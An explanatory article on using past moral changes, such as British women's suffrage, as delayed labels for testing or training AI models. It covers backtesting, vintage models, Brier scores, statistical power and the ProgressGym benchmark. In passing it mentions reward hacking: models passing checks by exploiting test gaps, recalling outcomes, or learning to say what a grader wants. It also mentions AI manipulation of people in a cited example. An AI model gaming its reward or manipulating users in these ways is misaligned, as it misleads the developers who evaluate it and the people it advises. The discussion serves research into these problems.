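# Historical moral change as delayed ground truth for training AI

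## Why look to moral history for a training signal?

Historical moral change as delayed ground truth is a proposed way of testing, and perhaps training, AI systems on moral questions. A developer gives a language model only texts written before some moral change, such as the abolition of slavery or votes for women, asks it about the practice then in dispute, and marks its answers against the view people later came to hold. This is a form of backtesting, which in finance means scoring a prediction method on past events using only information available before they happened. Developers improve language models largely by marking their output, and the method is meant to help them do this in ethics, where there is no agreed answer key.

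In machine learning, "ground truth" is the answer researchers treat as correct when they score a model's output. A delayed label is a correct answer that becomes available only long after the question is asked. For example, nobody can check a doctor's five-year prognosis until five years have passed. For moral questions, the delay can be a century or more, and the label is a later consensus, meaning the view that a particular society broadly holds at a particular later date.

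### Rewards that a program can check

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a language model, the model processes an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the one that came next. This procedure does not distinguish true sentences from false ones, or humane ones from cruel ones. If the text consists of pro-slavery pamphlets, the model that best predicts how they continue gets the best score. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans argues that because pretraining teaches imitation, anyone who wants a system that improves people's beliefs also needs "gold standard" examples of good behaviour for training and evaluation.

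Post-training turns the text predictor into a system that answers questions. Part of it is more imitation, now of good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number (the reward), and training makes the high-reward attempts more probable. For years the reward came mainly from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second neural network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and that network then scores far more answers than people could.

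Code and mathematics allow something cheaper and harder to fool. A developer may be unable to demonstrate the right path to an answer and still be able to check where the model ended up, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, explains: a patch passes its tests or fails them, and a numerical answer matches the known result or doesn't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs, factual look-ups and games to the list of checkable domains, and gives the training objective. With its signs turned round, so that training makes the quantity as large as possible, it reads:

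average of verify(*y*, *y\**) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *y* is the model's answer to a question and *y\** is the stored correct answer. The function "verify" returns a high score when the two agree. The last term, scaled by β, penalizes the model π for moving too far from π_ref, the reference version of the model. For a moral question, a developer can write down every part of this formula except *y\**.

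### Substitutes for a moral answer key

No program can check whether a hospital should tell a dying patient the truth against the family's wishes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) point out that ground-truth data for such questions is hard to build because moral frameworks conflict and bias is pervasive. They instead used an algorithm that finds labels by making a pretrained model's own moral judgments cohere, with no human supervision. Models fine-tuned on those labels matched or beat models fine-tuned on human labels. But the benchmarks rest on the judgments of present-day people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can recover current moral opinion without supervision, but it cannot show whether a model can improve on it.

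*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind that rewarded a small model for its arguments instead of its verdicts. The researchers extracted 156 dilemmas from classic novels, used a logic solver to confirm that no course of action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties, and had the model argue each dilemma from five ethical standpoints. The model compared its own arguments in pairs and was rewarded for the winners. Training made its verdicts more consistent. On hard cases, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its moral judgment did not improve. It sided with the narrator about as often as before (44.0% against 45.3%), and its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A larger model might do better on all of these tests, but the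 reward still wouldn't depend on which verdict is right. Fables were the only test where the researchers saw an unambiguous right answer, because a fable comes with its moral attached.

Others would rely on fields where answers can be checked. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes the researcher Carl Shulman's plan to train many advanced AIs with different rules of reasoning, find out which rules do best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the AI that uses those rules the questions that can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the habits that succeed in physics may be the wrong ones for ethics, and that good reasoning from bad moral intuitions may only produce conclusions that are more consistent but still wrong.

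### History as a source of examples

Evans names three sources of gold standard examples. The first is present-day human judges, who rate the model's output. This works only as far as the judges can tell good output from bad. The second is an algorithm, such as one that applies the rules of a board game to determine who won. Evans also includes here a neural network that imitates human raters, though such a network inherits the raters' mistakes. The third is historical data. If developers hide the recent past from a model, they can use what people did, found or wrote in that period as the answers.

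The examples in the talk are forecasts and discoveries. A model with no data after 2019 could try to predict the course of the pandemic from the early evidence. A model with a 1989 cutoff could try to reinvent the web, quantum computing or behavioural economics, which Evans calls "ideas we know to be good". For a model with a 1600 cutoff, the targets include Newton's laws and probability theory.

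No algorithm is available to supply the answers to moral questions, and present human judges share the moral outlook of their time, so the proposal turns to history. It keeps the training objective above, using a question that a person could have asked at the cutoff and taking the later consensus as *y\**. Unlike Shulman's plan, it stays within ethics, so it doesn't have to assume that skill at physics carries over, but its answer key is much less certain.

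### Better moral reasoning, and the fear of lock-in

One reason to want such a signal is to find out which ways of reasoning about hard questions work. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), a post from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this argument about forecasting. Developers have almost no ground truth for training models to predict more than a year ahead. A capable model trained on nothing from the last 3 years, or 30, or possibly 300, could serve as a "lab" for testing which kinds of argument do well over long spans. The moral version would compare, say, arguments from rights, from consequences and from analogy with settled cases, to see which brings a model with an 1800 cutoff closest to later views of slavery.

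The need is practical if AI systems will have to make moral judgments that no human has made. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses manipulation as its main example. People have a rough sense of when persuasion becomes manipulation, formed by experience with advertisers and parents. A system that predicts and controls human responses far better than any advertiser will constantly meet cases outside that experience. Often it cannot ask people about them, because how it frames the question would steer their answer. Carlsmith expects that advanced AIs will eventually know how humans would extend their concepts to such cases, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to reason that way. Testing a model on moral history measures only whether it can anticipate a moral change, whereas training on that history could affect what the model is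 inclined to do, though it might just become inclined to say what the grader wants.

The other motive is to prevent value lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of present values, including mistaken ones. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a framework for learning patterns of moral change from nine centuries of text, argues that current systems already pose this risk. Language models work as personal assistants, companions, authors and school tutors, and opinionated models measurably shift their users' beliefs. The models get their values from human text and ratings, which reflect the blind spots of their time. Users adopt those values and then produce the text and ratings used to train the next model. If a company in Liverpool in 1760 had trained a chatbot on the preferences of local merchants, the chatbot would have learned to defend the slave trade and repeated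 that defense to its pupils.

The evidence for the early steps of this argument is fairly good, but an experiment in which a chatbot changes someone's opinion is weak evidence that a whole society's views would stop changing. Rival models with different values might even unsettle opinion. The claim about blind spots in the ratings is easier to defend, and it is enough to make human feedback look incomplete as a source of moral training.

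A model rewarded for getting from the opinions of 1800 to those of 2026 may simply learn to reproduce the opinions of 2026, blind spots included, which is the outcome that people worried about lock-in want to prevent. Qiu and colleagues aim instead for what they call progress alignment, in which a model learns how moral views improve over time so that it can help them improve further. Whether a model would learn how views improve or merely learn to reproduce present ones is an empirical question, and a good score on past changes would not settle it.

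### The 1911 test

The scientific version of the proposal has had far more publicity. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis would count success as artificial general intelligence.

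Several groups have since made similar attempts, which *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"; 张, 2026) describes in a Chinese science newspaper. An independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it material such as the photoelectric effect and the elevator thought experiment that later helped Einstein develop general relativity. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the light quantum. But it mostly failed, reproducing the phrasing of old physics without connecting the phenomena. This is little evidence of what a frontier-scale model with the same cutoff would do, since nobody has trained one.

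The physics test is attractive because of the quality of its label. General relativity accounts for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory leaves unexplained, and it predicts how far the sun's gravity bends starlight, which astronomers measured during the eclipse of 1919. An examiner could ignore physicists' opinions and compare the model's theory with astronomical observations. The same comparison would show whether the model had produced a theory more accurate than Einstein's.

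A moral view can't be checked by observation, as the prediction of an eclipse can. The later view used to grade it is itself an opinion, so a model with an 1800 cutoff that reached a better moral view than today's would be marked wrong. The label also depends on the place and time it comes from. In 1959 Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in federal elections, and in 1971 they voted in favour by nearly the same margin. A model with a 1900 cutoff that supported women's suffrage would be marked wrong using the 1959 vote and right using the 1971 vote, even though its answer and reasons were the same.

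In physics, researchers can also check whether a model has found a principle or only a pattern when they know the true law. 张 recounts an experiment in which the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an orbital-mechanics model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravitation. When the researchers looked for the law the model had inferred, they found a different, incorrect one for each system. Someone who suspects that a model has learned how moral opinion shifts without learning the reasons behind those shifts has no comparable known answer to check it against.

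### What the proposal has to assume

A high score is meaningful only if the model does not know how the dispute turned out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a standing weakness of checkable rewards, which is that a solution can pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting gaps in a set of software tests. A model that answers by remembering that abolition won exploits the same weakness. Telling a current model to answer as if the year were 1800 is not enough, because such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes. This is why there is interest in vintage language models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, like the one in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). Later knowledge can leak into even these models. According to 张, a model with a 1930 cutoff sometimes answered questions about the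 1950s correctly.

The proposal must also assume that the later consensus is better than the opinion it replaced. Carlsmith doubts that points of agreement in ethics count as ground truth. Without this assumption, the reward trains a model to forecast opinion, whichever way opinion moves. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation by eight votes to one, and by the early 1930s more than two dozen states had laws providing for it. A model with an 1890 cutoff, graded against American law as it stood in 1930, would have been rewarded for approving of compulsory sterilisation.

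## How can a past moral change be used to score a model?

To backtest a model on a moral change, an examiner picks a cutoff date and gathers texts written before it. The examiner then asks the model a question in the language of the period and scores the answer against the label at a stated later date. For votes for women in Britain, the cutoff could be 1850 and the label date 1928.

Forecasters use backtests because the better method is too slow. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold standard as asking about events that haven't happened yet, waiting, and then scoring the predictions. That can take months or years for an election or a price, and for a moral change it could take longer than the examiner's lifetime.

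### Cutoff, texts and wording

The cutoff determines which arguments the model can have read. The Reform Act of 1832 limited the parliamentary vote to "male persons", but by 1850 the organised campaign against that limit had barely started. Harriet Taylor Mill's essay *The Enfranchisement of Women* appeared in 1851, and in 1866 Barbara Bodichon's committee collected the 1,500 signatures that UK Parliament's *Petitions* describes.

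The texts would still contain the case for women's votes. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Henry Hunt presented a petition in August 1832 from Mary Smith of Stanmore. She wanted a share in choosing the lawmakers because she paid taxes and was liable to every punishment in law, and she pointed out that a woman could inherit the Crown. Another member answered with a joke about mixed juries locked up together for the night. A magazine article on the same petition, digitised by the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition (NCSE), mocked a system in which a woman who held shares in the East India Company could help elect the rulers of India but not a Member of Parliament. The examiner also has to keep out later texts, because *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that they could let the model recall the outcome.

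The model in this example is imaginary. The earliest cutoff among the models compared in *A Language Model from 1913* is 1875. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model with a cutoff a decade before the date needed here, but its language is Classical Chinese.

Asking whether women will ever vote is too vague, because some women could vote in local elections before they could vote for Members of Parliament. *Votes for women before and after 1832* (Salmon, 2026) shows that women with property went on voting in some parish, poor-law and town elections after the Reform Act, and that about 1,200 could do so each year in Brighton. The question therefore has to name parliamentary elections. It also has to specify equal terms, because an Act of 1918 gave the vote to men at 21 but only to some women aged 30 or over. A usable version is "Will the law, by the end of the year 1928, admit women to vote for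 Members of Parliament upon the same terms as men?"

The meaning of "equal terms" changed between 1850 and 1928. In 1850 a man generally needed property to vote, and most married women could own none until 1882, so equal terms would have enfranchised a small number of widows and unmarried women. By 1928 equal terms meant that nearly every adult over 21 could vote. A model might rate the small reform as likely and the large one as very unlikely, and a single probability would not show which reform it was for.

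The date is also a clue, because nobody would pick 1928 at random. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. When they examined a set of forecasting questions that other researchers had written from later news reports, even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes/no answers right from such shortcuts. Asking the suffrage question for 1876, 1902 and 1928, which are 26 years apart, would hide the reason for the last date. The examiner should also ask about changes that people proposed in 1850 but that never happened.

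Finally, the questions have to use the period's vocabulary. "Suffragette", for example, dates from 1906, so it can't be used with a model whose cutoff is earlier. *Time Machine Experiments*, which put moral questions to a model with a 1930 cutoff, started from about 420 survey wordings and kept 12. Each had to be intelligible before 1930, ask for an evaluation instead of a fact, contain no explicitly moral words and matter in both periods. The paper turned each question into an unfinished sentence. A 1936 survey question about wives who take jobs became a statement that a married woman's taking paid work, when her husband can support the household, "is _, because _". The second blank makes the model give a reason, which an examiner can read separately from the verdict.

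### Collecting the answer and reading the label

A language model can't be scored on a single reply, because it gives different answers to the same question on different runs. The same researchers sampled each sentence repeatedly, discarded completions that were incoherent, circular or too hard for a human participant to guess, and favoured the position the model took most often. That suited their experiment, in which people had to predict the model's views, but an examiner scoring the model should keep every answer. If the model predicts in 30 of 100 runs that women will get the vote, the examiner can record a probability of 0.30. The examiner can instead take the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word and divide the "yes" probability by their sum. The two methods can give different results, and small changes in wording can affect both, so the examiner has to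 choose a method before seeing any scores.

The label for 1928 is unusually clear. The *Equal Franchise Act* (1928), passed on 2 July, provides that the parliamentary franchise "shall be the same for men and women". The bill had passed its second reading in the Commons by 387 votes to 10, according to *Ten Opponents of Woman Franchise*, a New Zealand newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. Hansard records that the Home Secretary, William Joynson-Hicks, told the House that the measure had for many years been the aim of most parties. This evidence shows only what members of Parliament accepted, but Britain had no national opinion polls in 1928, so the law and the lopsided vote have to serve as a proxy for the later consensus of the whole society. The examiner will have no better evidence than this for most older moral changes.

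### Forecasting, judging and arguing

A model can be asked to forecast whether Parliament will give women the vote, to judge whether it ought to, or to find arguments that would win over those who object. People easily confuse these tasks because the same historical episode can be used for all three. But Mary Smith, who petitioned for the vote in 1832, made the same moral judgement that Parliament would make in 1928, whatever she thought of her chances. A member who laughed at her petition could still have been an excellent forecaster of the next thirty years.

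The 1928 Act settles the forecasting question, because women either gained the vote on equal terms by then or didn't. It settles the question of what was right only if British opinion in 1928 was correct. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 that women will vote on equal terms by 1928 and 0.80 that they ought to (both numbers are invented). If the Act is used as the label for both, the model scores poorly on forecasting and well on moral judgment. A developer who wants moral advice from the model should care more about the second number, but only the first can be checked against history without a moral assumption.

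If the question is loosely worded, the model may also answer neither. For example, when asked whether it is proper for women to vote, it may just give the reply most common in print in 1850.

Producing arguments has no yes/no label at all. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans suggests two ways of testing how far a past model was from a later idea: give it hints and see whether it fills in the rest, or show it the later text and measure its surprisingness. Surprisingness is how improbable the model finds the text, in bits per byte:

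surprisingness = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

An examiner could take John Stuart Mill's 1867 speech for women's votes and a speech against him from the same debate, and check which one the 1850 model gives a higher probability. Both speeches have to come from the same debate because models are worse at predicting nearly all text written after their cutoff. The base model in *A Language Model from 1913* needs 1.24 bits per byte for text from before its cutoff and 1.60 for text from after it.

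A low figure for Mill could still mean only that he repeated the point about taxation that Mary Smith had made in 1832. It also wouldn't show that his arguments persuaded anybody. To show that, the examiner would need evidence of why opinion changed, and historians may never agree on the reasons.

### The Brier score

Forecasters commonly mark probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability:

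Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to "yes", and *y* is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 0.5 gets 0.25. The examiner averages the scores over several questions.

Squaring the error gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. If the real chance of an event is *r*, a forecaster who reports *p* has an expected score of *r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *r*. Plain accuracy doesn't give this incentive because it counts only which side of 0.5 the forecast fell on. A model that gave women's suffrage a 45% chance in 1850 would score the same as one that gave it no chance.

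The table applies the score to the suffrage question. **All the probabilities are invented**, and each forecaster gives the same probability for the end of 1927 and the end of 1928.

| Forecaster | Invented probability of equal votes | Brier score, label read at end of 1927 (*y* = 0) | Brier score, label read at end of 1928 (*y* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing changes" | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
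| Model with an 1850 cutoff | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Opinion always becomes more liberal" | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Moving the reading date by one year reverses the whole ranking. The Brier score is still correct for a single event, but an examiner who chooses the date after seeing the answers can choose the winner. The phrase "on the same terms" matters just as much. According to UK Parliament's *Women vote on same terms as men for first time*, 8.5 million women, about 40% of women in the country, met the conditions set in 1918. The answer to a question about whether *some* women could vote would therefore have been yes ten years earlier.

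### Baselines to beat

The first and last rows of the table are baselines, rules that require no reading or thought. "Nothing changes" does very well over short periods, because most moral opinions barely move from one year to the next. It looks very weak over 78 years on an issue that the examiner chose because it changed. "Opinion always becomes more liberal" has the opposite bias and does best on a list of famous reforms. So how well either rule does depends on how the examiner picks the issues.

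Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) set up a fair test in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* by publishing forecasts for 102 moral questions before the next wave of a long-running American survey came out. Their theory is that an opinion spreads faster the larger its "argument advantage", meaning how much easier it is to defend than its opposite by appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, which liberals and conservatives both accept as relevant. To measure this advantage, they had asked people which stock arguments supported each side of an issue.

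Sixty of the questions appeared in the 2021 survey. The average squared error, in percentage points, was 29.7 for the argument method and 32.7 for "no change". Extending each question's past trend also scored 29.7. The argument method got the direction of change right for 68% of questions, compared with 60% for extending the trend.

So moral opinion is somewhat predictable, but over three years the theory did only slightly better than a straight-line trend. Its advantage was much larger when the researchers retrospectively predicted 2018 from 2010, with an error of 19.9 against 27.8 for trends and 44.9 for no change. However, they had collected the argument ratings well after 2010, when some of the changes had already happened. Those changes may have affected which arguments people thought of, so the live three-year test is better evidence.

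Experts often fail to beat rules this simple. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments. In the first, 86 teams predicted a year of American data on matters such as racial bias and political polarisation. On average, the social scientists beat all three statistical baselines on only one of 12 measures, and on five in the second tournament. The paper cautions that "predicting" the past tests people's explanations more than their foresight, because people who know how a period went can draw on everything else that happened in it. A language model with no training data from after its cutoff would avoid this problem, which is a large part of its appeal.

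### Ten issues are too few

One issue isn't enough to separate skill from luck, and ten are barely enough. Suppose the examiner counts how many of ten yes/no issues the model gets right. Someone flipping a coin would get eight or more right with probability 56/1,024, or about 0.055, just above the usual 5% threshold for ruling out luck. The probability of getting nine or more is 11/1,024, or about 0.011, so the model has to get at least nine right.

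A model that predicts moral change with 70% accuracy would have remarkable foresight, but it would get nine or ten answers right in only about 15% of ten-issue tests. In the other 85%, the examiner could not rule out guessing. The examiner would need about 37 issues to have an 80% chance of detecting the model's ability.

A coin flip is also a weak baseline. If eight of the ten issues moved in a liberal direction, a rule that always predicts "more liberal" gets eight right without reading anything. A rule that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting all ten right, so even a perfect score would not show at the 5% level that the model had done better than such a rule.

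Moral reforms are connected, but these calculations treat each issue as a separate trial. Salmon lists the steps by which British women gained votes in local elections: town councils in 1869, school boards in 1870, county councils in 1888, and parish and district councils in 1894. An examiner who added the parliamentary Acts of 1918 and 1928 could count six successes, but a model that predicted one would very likely have predicted the rest. Joynson-Hicks called the 1928 bill "the logical conclusion of a series of Reform Bills" going back to 1832.

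Countries copy one another too. Women in New Zealand had voted in national elections since 1893, and the New Zealand report of the 1928 vote was headed "Following the Dominions". Counting both countries would partly count one change twice. Campaigns also share people and arguments, as the movements against slavery and for women's votes did.

Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If *n* outcomes all correlate with one another to the same degree ρ, they carry about as much information on the average as

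*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten issues and a correlation of 0.3, which is a guess but not an extravagant one, the result is 2.7.

When questions are correlated, a forecaster can also score well by luck. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pick one outcome for a big event, such as an election, and make every other prediction depend on it. If the guess is right, the forecaster beats more careful rivals on dozens of questions at once. In moral change, the equivalent might be whether individual rights keep gaining ground over inherited rank. A model that assumes they will could score highest on slavery, suffrage and divorce because of that one assumption, which might be right only by luck. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several separate periods, each with its own cutoff. For moral change, that means training several vintage models, with less text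 available for each earlier one.

Opinion surveys offer more questions, though over decades instead of centuries, and have the same problem on a smaller scale. Strimling and colleagues sorted their 60 questions into 21 themes. They found especially large errors in four themes, covering 14 questions, which they linked to the protests after George Floyd's murder and the attack on the Capitol. Without those 14 questions, the argument method got the direction right 76% of the time. But they chose to exclude them after seeing the results, so the 68% for all 60 questions is the safer figure.

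A wider search for historical questions might help. Penn State's *Predicting the Past* describes a project to collect up to 300 "retrodictions" about human rights, nuclear proliferation and sovereign debt. In each one, human experts make a claim about an unknown part of the past before later discoveries or declassified files settle it. This would be a much larger test of historical judgement, but whether a state hid a weapons programme is a question of fact, and skill at answering it may have little to do with ethics.

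### Why training is harder to justify than testing

Turning a test into a training signal is mechanically simple. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the negative Brier score as the reward, so smaller errors receive a higher reward. *Future-as-Label* (2026) does much the same with a logarithmic score. A developer could already use the suffrage question and its 1928 label in either system.

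Past moral changes are hard to use for training because there are so few of them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes outcome rewards as sparse and delayed even for ordinary forecasting, where new events resolve every day. The model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained on about 50,000 questions generated from news and another 2,000 from a forecasting site, whereas moral history might supply ten. If all ten are reforms that succeeded, a model that starts at 0.30 on each can cut its average Brier score from 0.49 to 0.01 by answering 0.90 every time. It would have learned to predict that every reform succeeds, which is the "always more liberal" baseline at much greater expense. One mistaken label would also make up a tenth of its training data.

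Training on outcomes also moves the model's knowledge cutoff. Once a developer has rewarded the 1850 model for predicting the end of American slavery in 1865, its parameters contain information about 1865, so its next answer about women's suffrage no longer relies only on what was known by 1850. Paleka and colleagues identify this as a basic obstacle to training on backtests. Training on events in date order prevents later events from revealing the outcomes of earlier ones, but the model then practises forecasting only from each event to the next. It never practises the 78-year forecast that made the suffrage question interesting.

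The developer also cannot use the same issue for both purposes. If the developer holds back three of the ten issues for a final test, the result will support almost no conclusions, because guessing by coin flip would get all three right one time in eight.

Finnveden's *Project ideas* suggests two ways around the shortage. The first is to pretrain a model on text in chronological order, which would give it a vast amount of practice at predicting what came next without special labels, though very little of that practice would concern moral change. The second, like Shulman's plan, is to use questions with known answers to find the best methods of reasoning. The ten moral issues would then be used only to compare methods, not to train the model.

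Comparing methods also uses up the labels, but more slowly. If a developer tries 20 unrelated ways of prompting the model and none is better than guessing, there is still about a 19% chance that at least one gets nine or more of the ten issues right. The developer would have to choose a method before seeing the scores, or test the best-scoring one on new issues.

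## What did ProgressGym build, and what did it find?

Ten famous reforms are too few to train a model on and barely enough to test one, so ProgressGym doesn't use them. Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, built a language model to represent the people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They gave every model the same moral questionnaire and treated its answers as the values of its century. An AI system that has seen the answers from earlier centuries can then be scored on how closely it matches those from later centuries. The delayed label is a profile of general values and doesn't include laws or votes.

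ProgressGym was an early attempt, in 2024, to turn moral history into a benchmark. In the version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Qiu and colleagues describe the results as "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

### Nine centuries of mostly English text

The raw material is about 1.8 million documents from four public collections, totaling 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022. The shares in the table's last column come from multiplying each collection's document count by its average document length.

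| Collection | Documents | Years | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law (legal and administrative documents) | 1,752,484 | 1710–2022 | 68.6% |
| Early English Books Online | 60,221 | 1473–1865 | 18.0% |
| Internet Archive (Library of Congress uploads) | 13,319 | 1770–2010 | 10.8% |
| Project Gutenberg | 3,130 | 1221–2011 | 2.5% |

Only Project Gutenberg has texts from before 1473, so the models of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries depend on some fraction of that 2.5%. One of these texts is *The Lady Poverty*, an allegory about Francis of Assisi. The dataset dates it to 1269 but contains a modern English version.

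The mix of documents also changes over time. Legal papers make up more than two-thirds of the collection, and none of them is older than 1710. If the eighteenth-century model sounds different from the seventeenth-century one, the reason may be that it was trained on more legal text. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and name the lack of cultural diversity as a main limitation. The collection is 99.94% English, so the "millennium of moral progress" in the paper's title is largely a record of what English speakers printed, translated or filed.

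Old texts are full of scanning errors and later editors' notes. A rule-based filter removed about 15% of the characters, and then Mistral-7B, a small modern language model, was prompted to correct the remaining errors, delete editors' additions, and translate older English and foreign languages into modern English. This made the texts readable, but it also means that many of the words come from a 2020s model. If Mistral-7B replaced an archaic moral term with the nearest modern one, the historical model learned the modern one.

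The collection shows some trace of moral change. The researchers had GPT-4 rate random samples for features such as religion and liberalism, and trained a simpler statistical model to rate the rest. The ratings for religion peak in the sixteenth century and drop sharply after the seventeenth, which fits the Reformation and the Enlightenment. But for texts from the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries, the simpler model's religion ratings were less accurate than a constant guess.

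### Modern models retrained on old text

Qiu and colleagues built the historical models from the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. They continued pretraining each version separately on each century's text. They then trained each resulting model to answer questions, using about 3,000 exchanges from modern datasets that GPT-4 had classified as timeless and free of moral opinion. They released every model both before and after this last step, 36 models in all.

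Meta had already trained Llama 3 on some 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of mostly modern text. The entire historical collection is perhaps 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth as much, and each model's further training used only its own century's part. So the "eighteenth-century" model had learned about abolition and women's suffrage before its training on the eighteenth-century texts began. Further training can make a model less likely to express what it learned earlier but may not erase it, so other groups train models from scratch on old text.

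The problem affects both the historical models that supply the ground truth and the AI that tries to anticipate them, because they have the same origin. PKU-Alignment's *Examinee*, a documentation page from the Peking University group behind the project, states that the AI by default starts as a copy of the examiner's initial model.

A sample exchange shows that the 70B thirteenth-century model still answers partly like a modern assistant. Asked how God and the King are related, it replies that God has authority over all creation, including the King, while the twenty-first-century model replies that it depends on the culture and religion. The two differ in the expected direction, but the thirteenth-century model adds that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king to be God's appointee. This sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a subject of Henry III.

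### Nineteen numbers for a century's values

To compare the models, the researchers collected 1,868 questions from three existing sets: a collection of moral dilemmas, a questionnaire on moral foundations and a questionnaire on worldviews. Rewording them and having a model write similar ones brought the total to 5,104. The questions measure 19 dimensions in four groups:

- **Basic morality:** five rules against killing, causing pain, disabling, and depriving others of freedom or pleasure.
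- **Social morality:** five rules on deceiving, cheating, keeping promises, obeying the law and doing one's duty.
- **Values:** the weight given to harm, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority and purity.
- **Views:** the pull of traditional, modern, post-modern and "integrated" worldviews.

In one question, a student who has missed a graded assignment can accept the situation or invent a family tragedy. GPT-4 helped remove questions that required knowledge of a particular period, so that every century's model could answer the same ones. As a result, the questionnaire measures general attitudes and has no dimension for slavery or voting rights. The closest dimension is the rule against depriving people of freedom. A model could accept slavery as an exception to that rule, and its score would barely drop.

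For each question, the program finds the probability that the model gives the answer being counted, averages it over several wordings, and adds it to the relevant dimension. The result, φ, is a list of 19 numbers. The program compares two lists by their cosine similarity:

similarity = φ(*a*) · φ(*b*) ÷ (|φ(*a*)| × |φ(*b*)|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the lists' overall size, so the similarity is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions.

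This measure can give models a high similarity even when they disagree, because probabilities are never negative. For example, if there were only two dimensions, a model that scored 0.6 and 0.4 and another that scored 0.4 and 0.6 would have a similarity of 0.92 despite their opposite priorities.

### The formal set-up and the three tasks

Qiu and colleagues define progress alignment as a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a standard way to describe an agent dealing with something whose true condition it cannot see directly. Here, the hidden thing is what people value. The process has these parts:

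- The **value state** *s* is what people value at a given time. In practice it is the parameters of the model that represents them, called the human proxy.
- An **action** *a* is a question or request that the AI puts to the human proxy.
- An **observation** ω is the proxy's reply, which gives the AI evidence about the value state. The proxy's own probabilities determine how likely each reply is.
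- The **transition rule** *T* determines the next value state.
- The **utility** *U* is the score for the whole run.

Each step lasts a century, so a run can have at most nine steps. The three tasks use the same kinds of state, action and observation but differ in *T* and *U*.

In **PG-Follow**, history takes its recorded course whatever the AI does. At each step, the AI learns from the current proxy's answers, and its score measures how similar it is to that proxy. The maximum total score is 8. The task tests whether an AI can keep up with moral change, which the researchers consider a prerequisite for more ambitious tasks.

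**PG-Predict** keeps the same history and gives the AI the same information, but compares it with every century. The score for one step is:

score = sum over each century *m* of [the highest similarity between the AI and any century from *m* onwards]

Take three centuries and three AIs with **invented** similarities, chosen so that each AI's similarities add up to 1.8:

| AI | Similarity to century 1 | Century 2 | Century 3 | PG-Predict score |
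|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the first century | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 1.80 |
| Closest to the second century | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.45 = 2.25 |
| Closest to the third century | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.90 = 2.70 |

The third AI's high similarity counts three times, because century 3 is among the candidates in all three terms, while the first AI's counts only once. If the centuries had happened in the opposite order, the first AI would have scored 2.70 and the third 1.80, even though neither AI's values had changed.

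The paper gives the maximum PG-Predict score as 45, but the printed formula would allow up to 81, since it adds nine terms in each of up to nine rounds. Using the scores to compare methods is therefore safer than converting them to percentages.

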